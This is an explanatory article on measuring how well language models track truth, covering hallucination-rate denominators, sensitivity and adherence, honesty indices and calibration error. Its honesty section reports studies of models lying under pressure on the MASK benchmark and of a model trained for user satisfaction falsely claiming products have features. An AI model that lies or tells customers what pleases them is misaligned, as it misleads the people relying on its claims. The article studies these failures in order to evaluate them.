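# Measuring how well language models track the truth, as a matter of degree

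## Why a hallucination rate is not enough

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When people ask it factual questions, some of its answers are fluent, specific and false. These answers are commonly called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Developers often report the problem as a single figure, the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong.

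A hallucination rate counts a model's errors. It doesn't show whether the model was any less confident when it was wrong, and it can fall just because the model declines more questions. Both limitations matter for measuring truth-tracking, the degree to which a model's assertions or confidence depend on what is true.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models work in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, usually 50,000 to 200,000 long (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation with the longer text.

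Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a model choosing from 50,000 tokens at each of twenty steps has about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations. Nobody can list the probability of every possible answer, so an evaluator has to rely on the answers that the decoder happens to produce.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In one OpenAI test, a popular chatbot gave three different titles for the doctoral thesis of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and all three were wrong.

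A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. If token i has the score z_i, sampling at temperature T gives it the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. As T approaches 0, the most probable token takes all the probability and sampling turns into greedy decoding; as T grows very large, every token becomes equally likely, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

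Suppose someone asks where an architect was born, and the model gives Lyon 60%, Lille 30% and Nantes 10%, each name being one token. At T = 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%. At T = 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. If the architect came from Lille, greedy decoding yields a wrong answer every time, while sampling at T = 1 yields the right one three times in ten. The order of the cities is the same at every temperature. Temperature "does not change what the model knows", in the words of *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026); it changes only how the decoder explores a distribution that already exists. A grader who sees the single word "Lyon" cannot tell whether its probability was 60% or 99%. (Nor does greedy decoding guarantee identical replies from a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the batching of requests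 and small numerical differences can shift the probabilities themselves.)

A model learns its probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Statements in this text aren't labelled true or false. The model can still learn spelling from the text because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a pet's birthday, to use OpenAI's example, in the same way. If it has never seen the date, it will still assign probabilities to possible dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to training that gives a model no way to distinguish false statements from facts.

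Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers train the model further on example replies, and then on human judgements of which replies are better, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another use of reinforcement learning, training models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Post-training affects how readily a model replies "I don't know" and how sure its answers sound, sometimes for the worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that post-training can make a model's confidence a poorer match for its accuracy even while the accuracy improves.

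### From an answer to a correctness label

To count errors, someone has to decide what an error is. A grader gives each answer a correctness label, usually "right" or "wrong". The grader may be a person, a rule that compares text, or another language model.

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It instructs the model under test to answer only if it is confident. A grading model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each reply with a reference answer and picks one of four labels. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" counts as correct and "28.0" as incorrect. "25" counts as partially correct, because it is accurate but lacks the decimal. If the model replies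 that it is not certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

Most measures of truth-tracking allow only right and wrong, so a grader has to mark the rounded answer "25" as one or the other. A model that rounds a lot will score better or worse depending on which the grader chooses.

### Three denominators

Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that only 35% of the papers they audited define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. But even for short questions with one right answer, where errors are easy to count, the rate depends on the denominator.

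Suppose a model answers C of N questions correctly and W incorrectly, and abstains (declines to answer) on the rest. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as W/N, the number of errors divided by all questions. It separately reports W/(C + W), the number of errors divided by attempted questions. W/N equals W/(C + W) multiplied by coverage, the share of questions the model attempts.

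Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, W/(N − C), so the denominator includes partially correct answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants with memory, also divides by all failures, including refusals, which it identifies by searching replies for typical refusal phrases.

OpenAI has published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer model has the lower hallucination rate whether the rate is calculated over all questions or only attempted ones, but the size of the difference depends on that choice. The older model's rate is nearly three times as high over all questions (75% against 26%), but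 less than one and a half times as high over attempted questions (76% against 54%).

For other pairs of models, the order itself changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested MiniCPM5-2B, a small model. It attempted only 29% of the AA-Omniscience questions and got 8% of all questions right. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, was −12, so it answered about 20% of all questions wrongly. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models at the time, with 67% right and a net score of 43. It therefore answered about 24% wrongly, a larger share than MiniCPM5-2B.

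| Model | Right | Wrong, over all questions | Wrong, over attempted questions | Wrong, over questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |

(The 26% counts only right and wrong answers as attempts; partially correct ones would lower it slightly.)

MiniCPM5-2B does slightly better when its error rate is calculated over all questions, and much better when it is calculated over questions not answered correctly. It does far worse over attempted questions, where about seven in ten of its answers are false. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate over all questions is the chance that a model gives a false answer to a question from the test. The rate over attempted questions is the chance that an answer it gives is false, which is what a person reading the answer would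 want to know. The rate over questions not answered correctly is the chance that a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

A model can lower two of the three rates by declining to answer. If it declines every question, its rate is zero over all questions and over questions not answered correctly, and undefined over attempted questions. Something close to this happens in practice. The lowest rate on that version of the leaderboard, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, an even smaller model. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on descriptions of people, places and things, reports a milder case. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama, which abstained more often, had a hallucination rate of 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

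Dividing by the questions not answered correctly also means that the rate can rise as a model learns. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it declined, and nothing else changes, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate rises to 10/15, or 67%. This may be part of why strong models can look poor on this measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It gets about 12% of all questions wrong, but its hallucination rate is about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon have the lowest rates, 4%, followed by the small LFM3-1.7B with 8%.

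Readers of a published hallucination rate may be unable to find out which fraction it is. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement page and found that the figure fell to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI's explanation was that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card, the model's technical document, did not even give the number of test items.

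The same card contains a second hallucination rate, which counts a reply as a failure if it has any factual error. OpenAI computes this rate on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns that it will be much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

### Two models with the same rate

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, abstain on none and get 70 right each, as judged by the same grader. Both have a hallucination rate of 30%, whether we count all questions or only attempted ones. Each model also gives a confidence level with every answer.

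| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 99% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| B | 80% | 40 | 13 | 27 |

Which model tracks the truth better?

A could be considered better because it states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. B overstates its confidence in both groups, and badly in the lower one, where it states 80% and gets 13 out of 40 right. But A gives every answer the same figure, which doesn't help a person decide which 30 answers to check, whereas most of B's errors are among the answers with its lower figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its mistakes. They also observe that a model which always reports 70%, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Which model is better therefore depends on how "better" is defined,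 and the available measures define it in several ways.

Most of them use the same two inputs for each answer. The correctness label is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. Each of B's three confident errors, for instance, has a confidence score of 0.99 and a label of 0. The model can state its confidence as a percentage, or evaluators can compute a score from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

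Measures of calibration error compare confidence scores with the share of answers that are right, for example by checking whether 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Ranking measures ignore the size of the scores and test whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Proper scoring rules penalise each score according to how the answer turned out, and a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. Selective prediction measures how many errors remain when a system withholds its least confident answers. Penalised abstention penalises wrong answers and checks whether the model declines to answer when the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain, so it can work without a confidence score. Semantic entropy and agreement between answers measure how far several answers to the same question differ in meaning. Correctness labels are used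 only afterwards, to test whether the questions on which the answers differ are also the ones the model gets wrong.

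## What it means to track truth to a degree

The idea of tracking the truth comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at noon, when its hands happen to point to twelve, has a true belief about the time. Few people would call it knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing at ten past. In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if her belief depends on the fact. For a person S who truly believes a statement p, he set two further conditions, which Genin, in *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge*, lists under their usual names:

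- Sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe it.
- Adherence: if p were true, S would believe it.

The belief about the clock fails sensitivity. Adherence deals with the opposite fault: someone who hardly ever believes anything will rarely believe a falsehood, but she will miss most truths as well. Genin compares the conditions with the two errors that statisticians try to avoid. A drug trial that approves a useless drug makes a Type I error, which is a failure of sensitivity. A trial that overlooks a drug that works makes a Type II error, a failure of adherence. (Doctors use the word differently. The "sensitivity" of a medical test is the share of ill people it detects, which corresponds to adherence here.)

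Philosophers have mostly argued about whether these conditions define knowledge, which an evaluator of language models doesn't need to settle. Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, treats sensitivity as an imperfect proxy for a belief's responsiveness to the facts, which is what a measure of truth-tracking should capture. Topey sees no comparable value in adherence, but an evaluator needs it because a model that denied every statement would never affirm a falsehood and would get a perfect score for sensitivity.

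### From yes or no to a degree

Nozick's conditions either hold or fail. Roush (2005), in *Tracking Truth*, replaced them with conditional probabilities, which can take any value from 0 to 1. If b(p) means that S believes p, the conditions in her later *Sensitivity and Closure* (2012) are:

P(not b(p) | p is false) > s (sensitivity)

P(b(p) | p is true) > t (adherence)

The thresholds s and t depend on how bad false beliefs and missed truths are for whoever is judging S. *Tracking Truth* (2005) sets both at 0.95, according to Arló-Costa's 2006 review. The book also sets a threshold for belief, counting S as believing p if she would bet at least 19 times as much on p as on its negation.

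Probabilities let an evaluator compare two believers who both fall short of the thresholds, and work out how errors build up over a chain of inferences. Suppose S has a sensitivity of 0.95 to one statement and infers a second from it. Suppose also that if she did not believe the first, there would be a 95% chance that she would not believe the second either. Roush calculates that her sensitivity to the second statement is then at least about 0.90, the product of the two figures. After two such inferences the minimum is 0.86, and after three it is 0.81.

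For a language model, both probabilities are easy to estimate. An evaluator shows the model a list of true and false statements and counts how many of each it affirms.

### One hundred statements

Suppose the list has 100 statements, 90 of them true. Model A affirms every statement whether or not it is true, so it is right 90% of the time. It has perfect adherence because it affirms every truth, but no sensitivity because it also affirms every falsehood.

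Model B affirms 81 of the 90 true statements and 1 of the 10 false ones. It is right about 81 truths and 9 falsehoods, so its accuracy is also 90%. But it affirms truths at a rate of 0.9 and falsehoods at a rate of 0.1. The difference between these rates, 0.8, is a simple measure of truth-tracking. This difference is 1 for a model that affirms every truth and no falsehoods, and 0 for model A.

Another option is to calculate the correlation between being true and being affirmed. For two yes-or-no variables it equals

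r = (h − f) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))],

where h and f are the affirmation rates on truths and falsehoods, π is the share of statements that are true and q is the share that the model affirms. Model B affirms 82 statements out of 100, so r = 0.8 × √(0.09 / 0.1476), or 0.62.

Now suppose that the list has 50 true and 50 false statements, and that both models keep the same affirmation rates.

| Model | True / false statements | Truths affirmed | Falsehoods affirmed | Accuracy | Difference in rates | Correlation |
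|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 10 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0 | undefined |
| B | 90 / 10 | 81 | 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| A | 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | undefined |
| B | 50 / 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.80 |

(Model A's correlation is undefined because its answers never vary.)

Model B behaves the same way on both lists, but its correlation with the truth rises from 0.62 on the first list to 0.80 on the balanced one because its denials are more often correct there. Half of the 18 statements it denies on the first list are true, compared with only 5 of the 50 it denies on the balanced list. A correlation with truth therefore depends partly on the test set, and two published correlations are hard to compare if the tests had different shares of true statements.

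The difference in rates avoids this problem but still depends on which falsehoods the test contains. A model that easily rejects "Paris is the capital of Japan" may accept a date that is wrong by one year. If the test's compilers replace obvious falsehoods with subtle ones, f will probably rise and the difference will shrink, even though the model is the same.

### Honesty relates statements to beliefs

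The example treats an affirmation as a belief, but a model could affirm something that it internally rates as improbable. Truth-tracking concerns how well a model's assertions, or its confidence, match the facts, while honesty concerns whether its assertions match its beliefs. A model with false beliefs can therefore be honest and still assert falsehoods.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure of the link between belief and assertion. They took the title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth. Their Bullshit Index is

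BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where y is 1 if the model claims that a statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and p is the model's internal belief. To estimate p, they put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of the first token of its reply. The correlation is

r(p, y) = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements claimed true and claimed false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of statements claimed true.

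If a model gives half of the statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, σ is 0.4. A sincere model claims that exactly the first half are true, so r = (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. If the model instead picks claims by tossing a coin, μ₁ and μ₀ are about equal, so r is about 0 and the index is about 1. A systematic liar claims that the improbable half are true and the probable half false, so r = (0.1 − 0.9) / 0.4 × 0.5 = −1. The index doesn't depend on the sign of r, so the liar scores 0, the same as the sincere model.

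This is because the index measures indifference, and a liar isn't indifferent to what it believes, since it has to say the opposite. Liang and colleagues tell readers to check the sign of r, which is positive for sincere models and negative for liars. The table below compares four imaginary models on 50 true and 50 false statements. The informed models' beliefs match the facts, while the misinformed model's beliefs are unrelated to them.

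| Model | Truths affirmed | Falsehoods affirmed | Bullshit Index | Claims that contradict its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and sincere | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Misinformed and sincere | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Informed liar | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Informed but indifferent | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |

Three of the four score 0 on the index, although only one of them is any use to a person who takes its claims at face value. (The liar would be just as useful to someone who knew to reverse everything it said.)

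In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues used 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer choose between products. The customer wants a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The experimenters wrote three versions of each scenario: the assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. A second language model then classified what the assistant claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction:

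| Assistant's information about the feature | Claims product has it, before training | Claims product has it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In Roush's terms, the training raised adherence from 0.875 to 0.978 and cut sensitivity from 0.882 to 0.321. The difference in affirmation rates fell from 0.76 to 0.30. An evaluator who tested only products with the feature would have concluded that the model had improved.

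The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the facts more than it confused the model about them. This is good evidence about one kind of training applied to small models. Their scores for two larger models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, are harder to interpret because they come only from scenarios in which the assistant had unfavourable information. If the right answer is always the same, a model's beliefs may hardly vary, and that alone could make its correlation low.

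*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts individual lies instead. Each of its 1,500 test items concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, followed by two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. If they agree and the statement under pressure contradicts them, that statement counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the known answer. The informed liar in the table above would therefore get the highest possible score for accuracy and the lowest for honesty.

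Ren and colleagues list lie rates for models from early 2025 or before. Among these, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63% of items, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 27%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models that knew more were not more honest and may have been less so. Some of the negative correlation could come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief is never scored as lying, and Ren and colleagues found that smaller models failed the consistency checks more often.

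The method also relies on a language model to interpret the replies. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had just lied, and its answers matched their labels in 84% of cases.

### Frequencies and counterfactuals

Nozick's conditions concern what would happen if a particular statement were false. A fixed test set can't show this, because the truth of each statement in it never changes. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is always true, so the rate at which a model affirms falsehoods has to be measured on other statements.

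Roush considers conditional probabilities an improvement on counterfactuals. To judge what S would believe if p were false, philosophers usually imagine the situation most similar to the real one in which p is false. Roush objects that similarity picks out the wrong situations. Suppose you are looking at a tree. In one imaginary situation, a freak cosmic ray has vaporised the tree and now looks exactly like it. In another, landscapers have removed the tree. The cosmic ray situation is more similar to the real one because the rest of the world is almost unchanged, but it is far too improbable to cast doubt on whether you know there is a tree. A conditional probability includes both situations and weights each by how likely it is.

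Arló-Costa replies that conditional probabilities follow a different logic from Nozick's counterfactuals, so Roush is describing something different from what Nozick described. He also asks whose probabilities they are. Genin adds that some facts have no frequency. For example, a drug's true average effect is fixed, and no repeated process makes it zero on some occasions and not on others. He prefers to calculate how a procedure would behave in each possible world, without assigning probabilities to the worlds.

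For a test set, the answer to Arló-Costa's question is that the people who compiled the test fixed the frequencies. But the resulting rates hold only for statements like those in the test. They are evidence of how a model handles a class of statements, and much weaker evidence of how it handles any single one.

Experimenters can come closer to a counterfactual by changing the fact itself. Liang and colleagues gave an assistant the same scenario with a feature present and then absent. Since nothing else changed, any systematic difference in the replies was due to the feature. The experiment showed whether the assistant's claims depended on information in the prompt, but it did not test what the assistant had learned in training.

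Whether a model tracks a fact it learned in training depends on when the fact changes. Had Australia chosen another capital, the text that models learn from would have been different, and their answers probably would have been too. If the government moved the capital tomorrow, a model working only from its training would still name Canberra. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes these cases. Training can pass on the effects of people's past corrections, but once it ends, no new change in the world can affect the output of a text-only system. A search tool or a sensor can let such changes affect the output, but only for the tasks it serves. Running code, for example, can expose a programming error but not an outdated fact about a capital. Reynolds therefore assesses the model, tools and checks together, and uses "truth-tracking" in a weaker sense than Nozick's,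 to mean patterned support for getting things right. A model can score high on a fixed test and still be completely unable to detect that an answer has since become false.

### Truths that could not have been false

Evaluators often test language models on mathematics, but sensitivity is hard to apply to truths such as 17 × 24 = 408, which could not have been false. On the standard account, a conditional whose if-clause is impossible is automatically true, so anyone who believes the equation is sensitive to it, even if she guessed. Roush's version also has a problem, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.

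Roush handles logical truths separately. They impose relations between statements, and someone who appreciates them will adjust her beliefs to fit. To know that q implies p, someone must believe the implication. There must also be a high probability that she believes p given that she believes q, and a high probability that she does not believe q given that she does not believe p. Roush does not require a proof, since most people can follow simple implications that they couldn't prove. An evaluator could apply this to a model by checking whether it accepts the consequences of what it affirms.

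Topey suggests that a person who wonders whether her own belief is true by luck should consider a wider range of situations, including every one that she can't rule out by reasoning alone, even if it is in fact impossible. For example, someone who hasn't worked out 17 × 24 can't yet rule out that the answer is 418.

Using frequencies in a test set avoids this difficulty. Although 17 × 24 = 408 cannot be false, an equation chosen at random from a list can be. If half the equations on the list are wrong, the rate at which a model affirms the wrong ones is well defined, and a model that accepts every equation has no sensitivity.

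This works for measuring how a model handles a class of statements, but it doesn't establish that the model knows any one of them. Even Roush's full theory may be too lenient to establish that. In *Tracking the Evidence*, Weatherson (2006) argues that the theory makes knowledge far too easy to acquire, especially knowledge of complex statements, and suggests that tracking may work better as part of a theory of evidence.

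### Whether a model has beliefs

A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show why a single correct completion is weak evidence of knowledge, though many researchers have counted it as knowledge. If the answer varies with the prompt, it isn't obvious that the model has a belief about the capital, or which answer expresses it.

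Fierro and colleagues translate philosophical definitions into tests for models. In the simplest sense, a model believes p if it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives. In a stricter sense, it must also believe everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it. A model that outputs "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami" should also get the league and the country right. Any statement has endlessly many consequences, so a practical test of the stricter sense has to pick the relevant ones.

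They set out five definitions of knowledge:

- true belief in the strict sense;
- true belief with a justification;
- a basic state that cannot be analysed further;
- true belief that results from aiming at the truth;
- belief that leads to correct predictions.

In a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge, so "the model knows that p" may mean different things to different readers.

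*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a model's internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that high confidence in a statement comes with low confidence in its negation. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for arithmetic. And the model should use it in producing its output.

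Judging how well a model tracks truth requires several criteria because one alone can mislead. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Its accuracy was high on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had been detecting something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

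They also argue that a language model could track truth even though its training only rewards predicting text. Evolution selected for reproduction, and humans still track the truth about some things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Representing what is true could likewise help a model predict text.

The strongest evidence that models can have stable beliefs despite varying answers comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat each answer as a noisy reading of one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief that something is the case. For yes-or-no decisions they assume that

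logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z). The number a shifts the point at which the model switches from no to yes, and b sets how sharply it switches. With a = 0 and b = 1, a belief of 0.8 leads to "yes" 80% of the time. With b = 3, it does so 98% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder tested models on three tasks: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each task they took 500 cases and gave the model 16 prompts about each. In some prompts the model had to state a probability, in others make a decision, and in others bet at given odds. They then estimated z from the stated probabilities and used it to predict the decisions, or the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80%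 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable and more likely to give contradictory answers, for example by giving an event a 60% chance and then refusing a bet that would be favourable at that probability.

So the objection applies strongly to weak models and much less to strong ones, at least on these tasks. But a predictable belief can still be false. A model that was firmly and consistently wrong about every patient would also fit the equation well, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein list accuracy separately from coherence.

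The hidden number can also change as a model reasons about a question. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then asked it several questions from that point, and found that its beliefs had shifted during the reasoning. An evaluator may therefore get a different figure depending on whether they record the model's confidence before or after it reasons.

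## Calibration and its error measures

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

E[f | C = c] = c for every c,

where C is the confidence score, f is the correctness label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and E is the average over questions and the model's answers to them.

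Calibration is a demanding condition, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the forecaster's average probability of rain should equal the share of days on which it rains. We could also require the two to match on days when the forecast exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a stricter standard, under which it should rain on about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on at every level.

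### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Few answers in a test may share the same confidence score, so evaluators sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

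Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where B_m is the set of answers in bin m, |B_m| is how many there are, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin.

Models A and B, which each answered 100 questions with a hallucination rate of 30% and no abstentions, make a simple example.

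| Model | Share of answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.190 |

A's ECE is 0, the best possible, and B's is 0.024 + 0.190 = 0.214.

But A's score doesn't help find its wrong answers. Checking 30 of A's answers will turn up 9 errors on average, compared with about 20 from checking 30 of the answers that B marked 80%. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get a score like A's by attaching that figure to every answer without reading the questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this a weakness of ECE.

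B's fault is also easier to correct. An engineer can replace B's 99% scores with 95% and its 80% scores with 32.5%, which is called recalibration. The ECE on these answers then drops to 0, and the scores still separate the reliable answers from the doubtful ones. The new figures came from the same 100 answers, so the engineer should test them on fresh questions. Recalibration can't help A, because all of its answers have the same score.

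### How bins hide errors and create them

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.6 and gets 40 of them right, then gives 50 with confidence 0.8 and gets only 30 right. Its confidence is misleading, since it is wrong more often when it is more confident. If one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If the two groups fall in separate bins, each has a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2.

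Merging bins can never raise the ECE of a given set of answers, because opposite errors cancel within a bin but not between bins. A developer who wants a low ECE can therefore use wide bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, all with confidence very close to 0.7, and an evaluator divides them into bins of equal size. The true calibration error is zero, but the ECE will on average be:

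| Number of bins | Answers per bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.42 |

When a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, often six or eight are right instead of seven. ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so these chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. With one answer per bin, the gap is 0.3 for a right answer and 0.7 for a wrong one, which averages 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The estimate is therefore biased, meaning it is too high on average. This bias distorts comparisons between tests of different sizes, because with the same bins, a well-calibrated model will tend to have a higher ECE on 200 questions than on 5,000.

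### Debiased and smoothed estimates

A debiased estimator subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. This is easiest with squared gaps. In a bin of n answers with accuracy a, chance adds about a(1 − a)/(n − 1) to the squared gap. The evaluator subtracts that amount in each bin, takes the weighted average over the bins, and then takes the square root. For B, the correction lowers the result from 0.302 to 0.297. The change is small because B has fairly large bins and one very wide gap.

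In small bins the correction can exceed the squared gap. If a bin has ten answers with confidence 0.7 and eight are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.018, which leaves −0.008. A negative squared error makes no sense for a single bin, but over many bins the negative and positive values average out. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, so the result isn't comparable with a published ECE (B's was 0.214). Debiasing also doesn't correct for opposite errors that cancel within a bin.

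A smoothed estimator does away with bins. With ten equal bins, scores of 0.799 and 0.801 land in different bins although they are practically the same. Smoothing instead compares each answer with its neighbours. At confidence c, the smoothed gap is

g(c) = Σ_i w_i (y_i − p_i) / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = exp(−(p_i − c)² / 2h²),

where p_i is the confidence score of answer i, y_i is its correctness label and h sets how far the neighbourhood extends. The calibration error is the average size of g(c) over all the answers.

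The evaluator still has to choose h. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the smoothed error is 0.20 for h = 0.05, 0.15 for h = 0.1 and less than 0.01 for h = 0.5. A large h hides miscalibration, as a wide bin does, while a very small h makes the estimate noisy, as narrow bins do.

### Calibration within groups

Neither repair helps when calibration errors on different kinds of questions cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 medical questions, all with 70% confidence, and gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the medical questions right. Its overall accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%, so its ECE is 0 however the evaluator draws the bins. But it is underconfident by 20 points in history and overconfident by 20 points in medicine, so its stated confidence would mislead a patient who asks it only medical questions.

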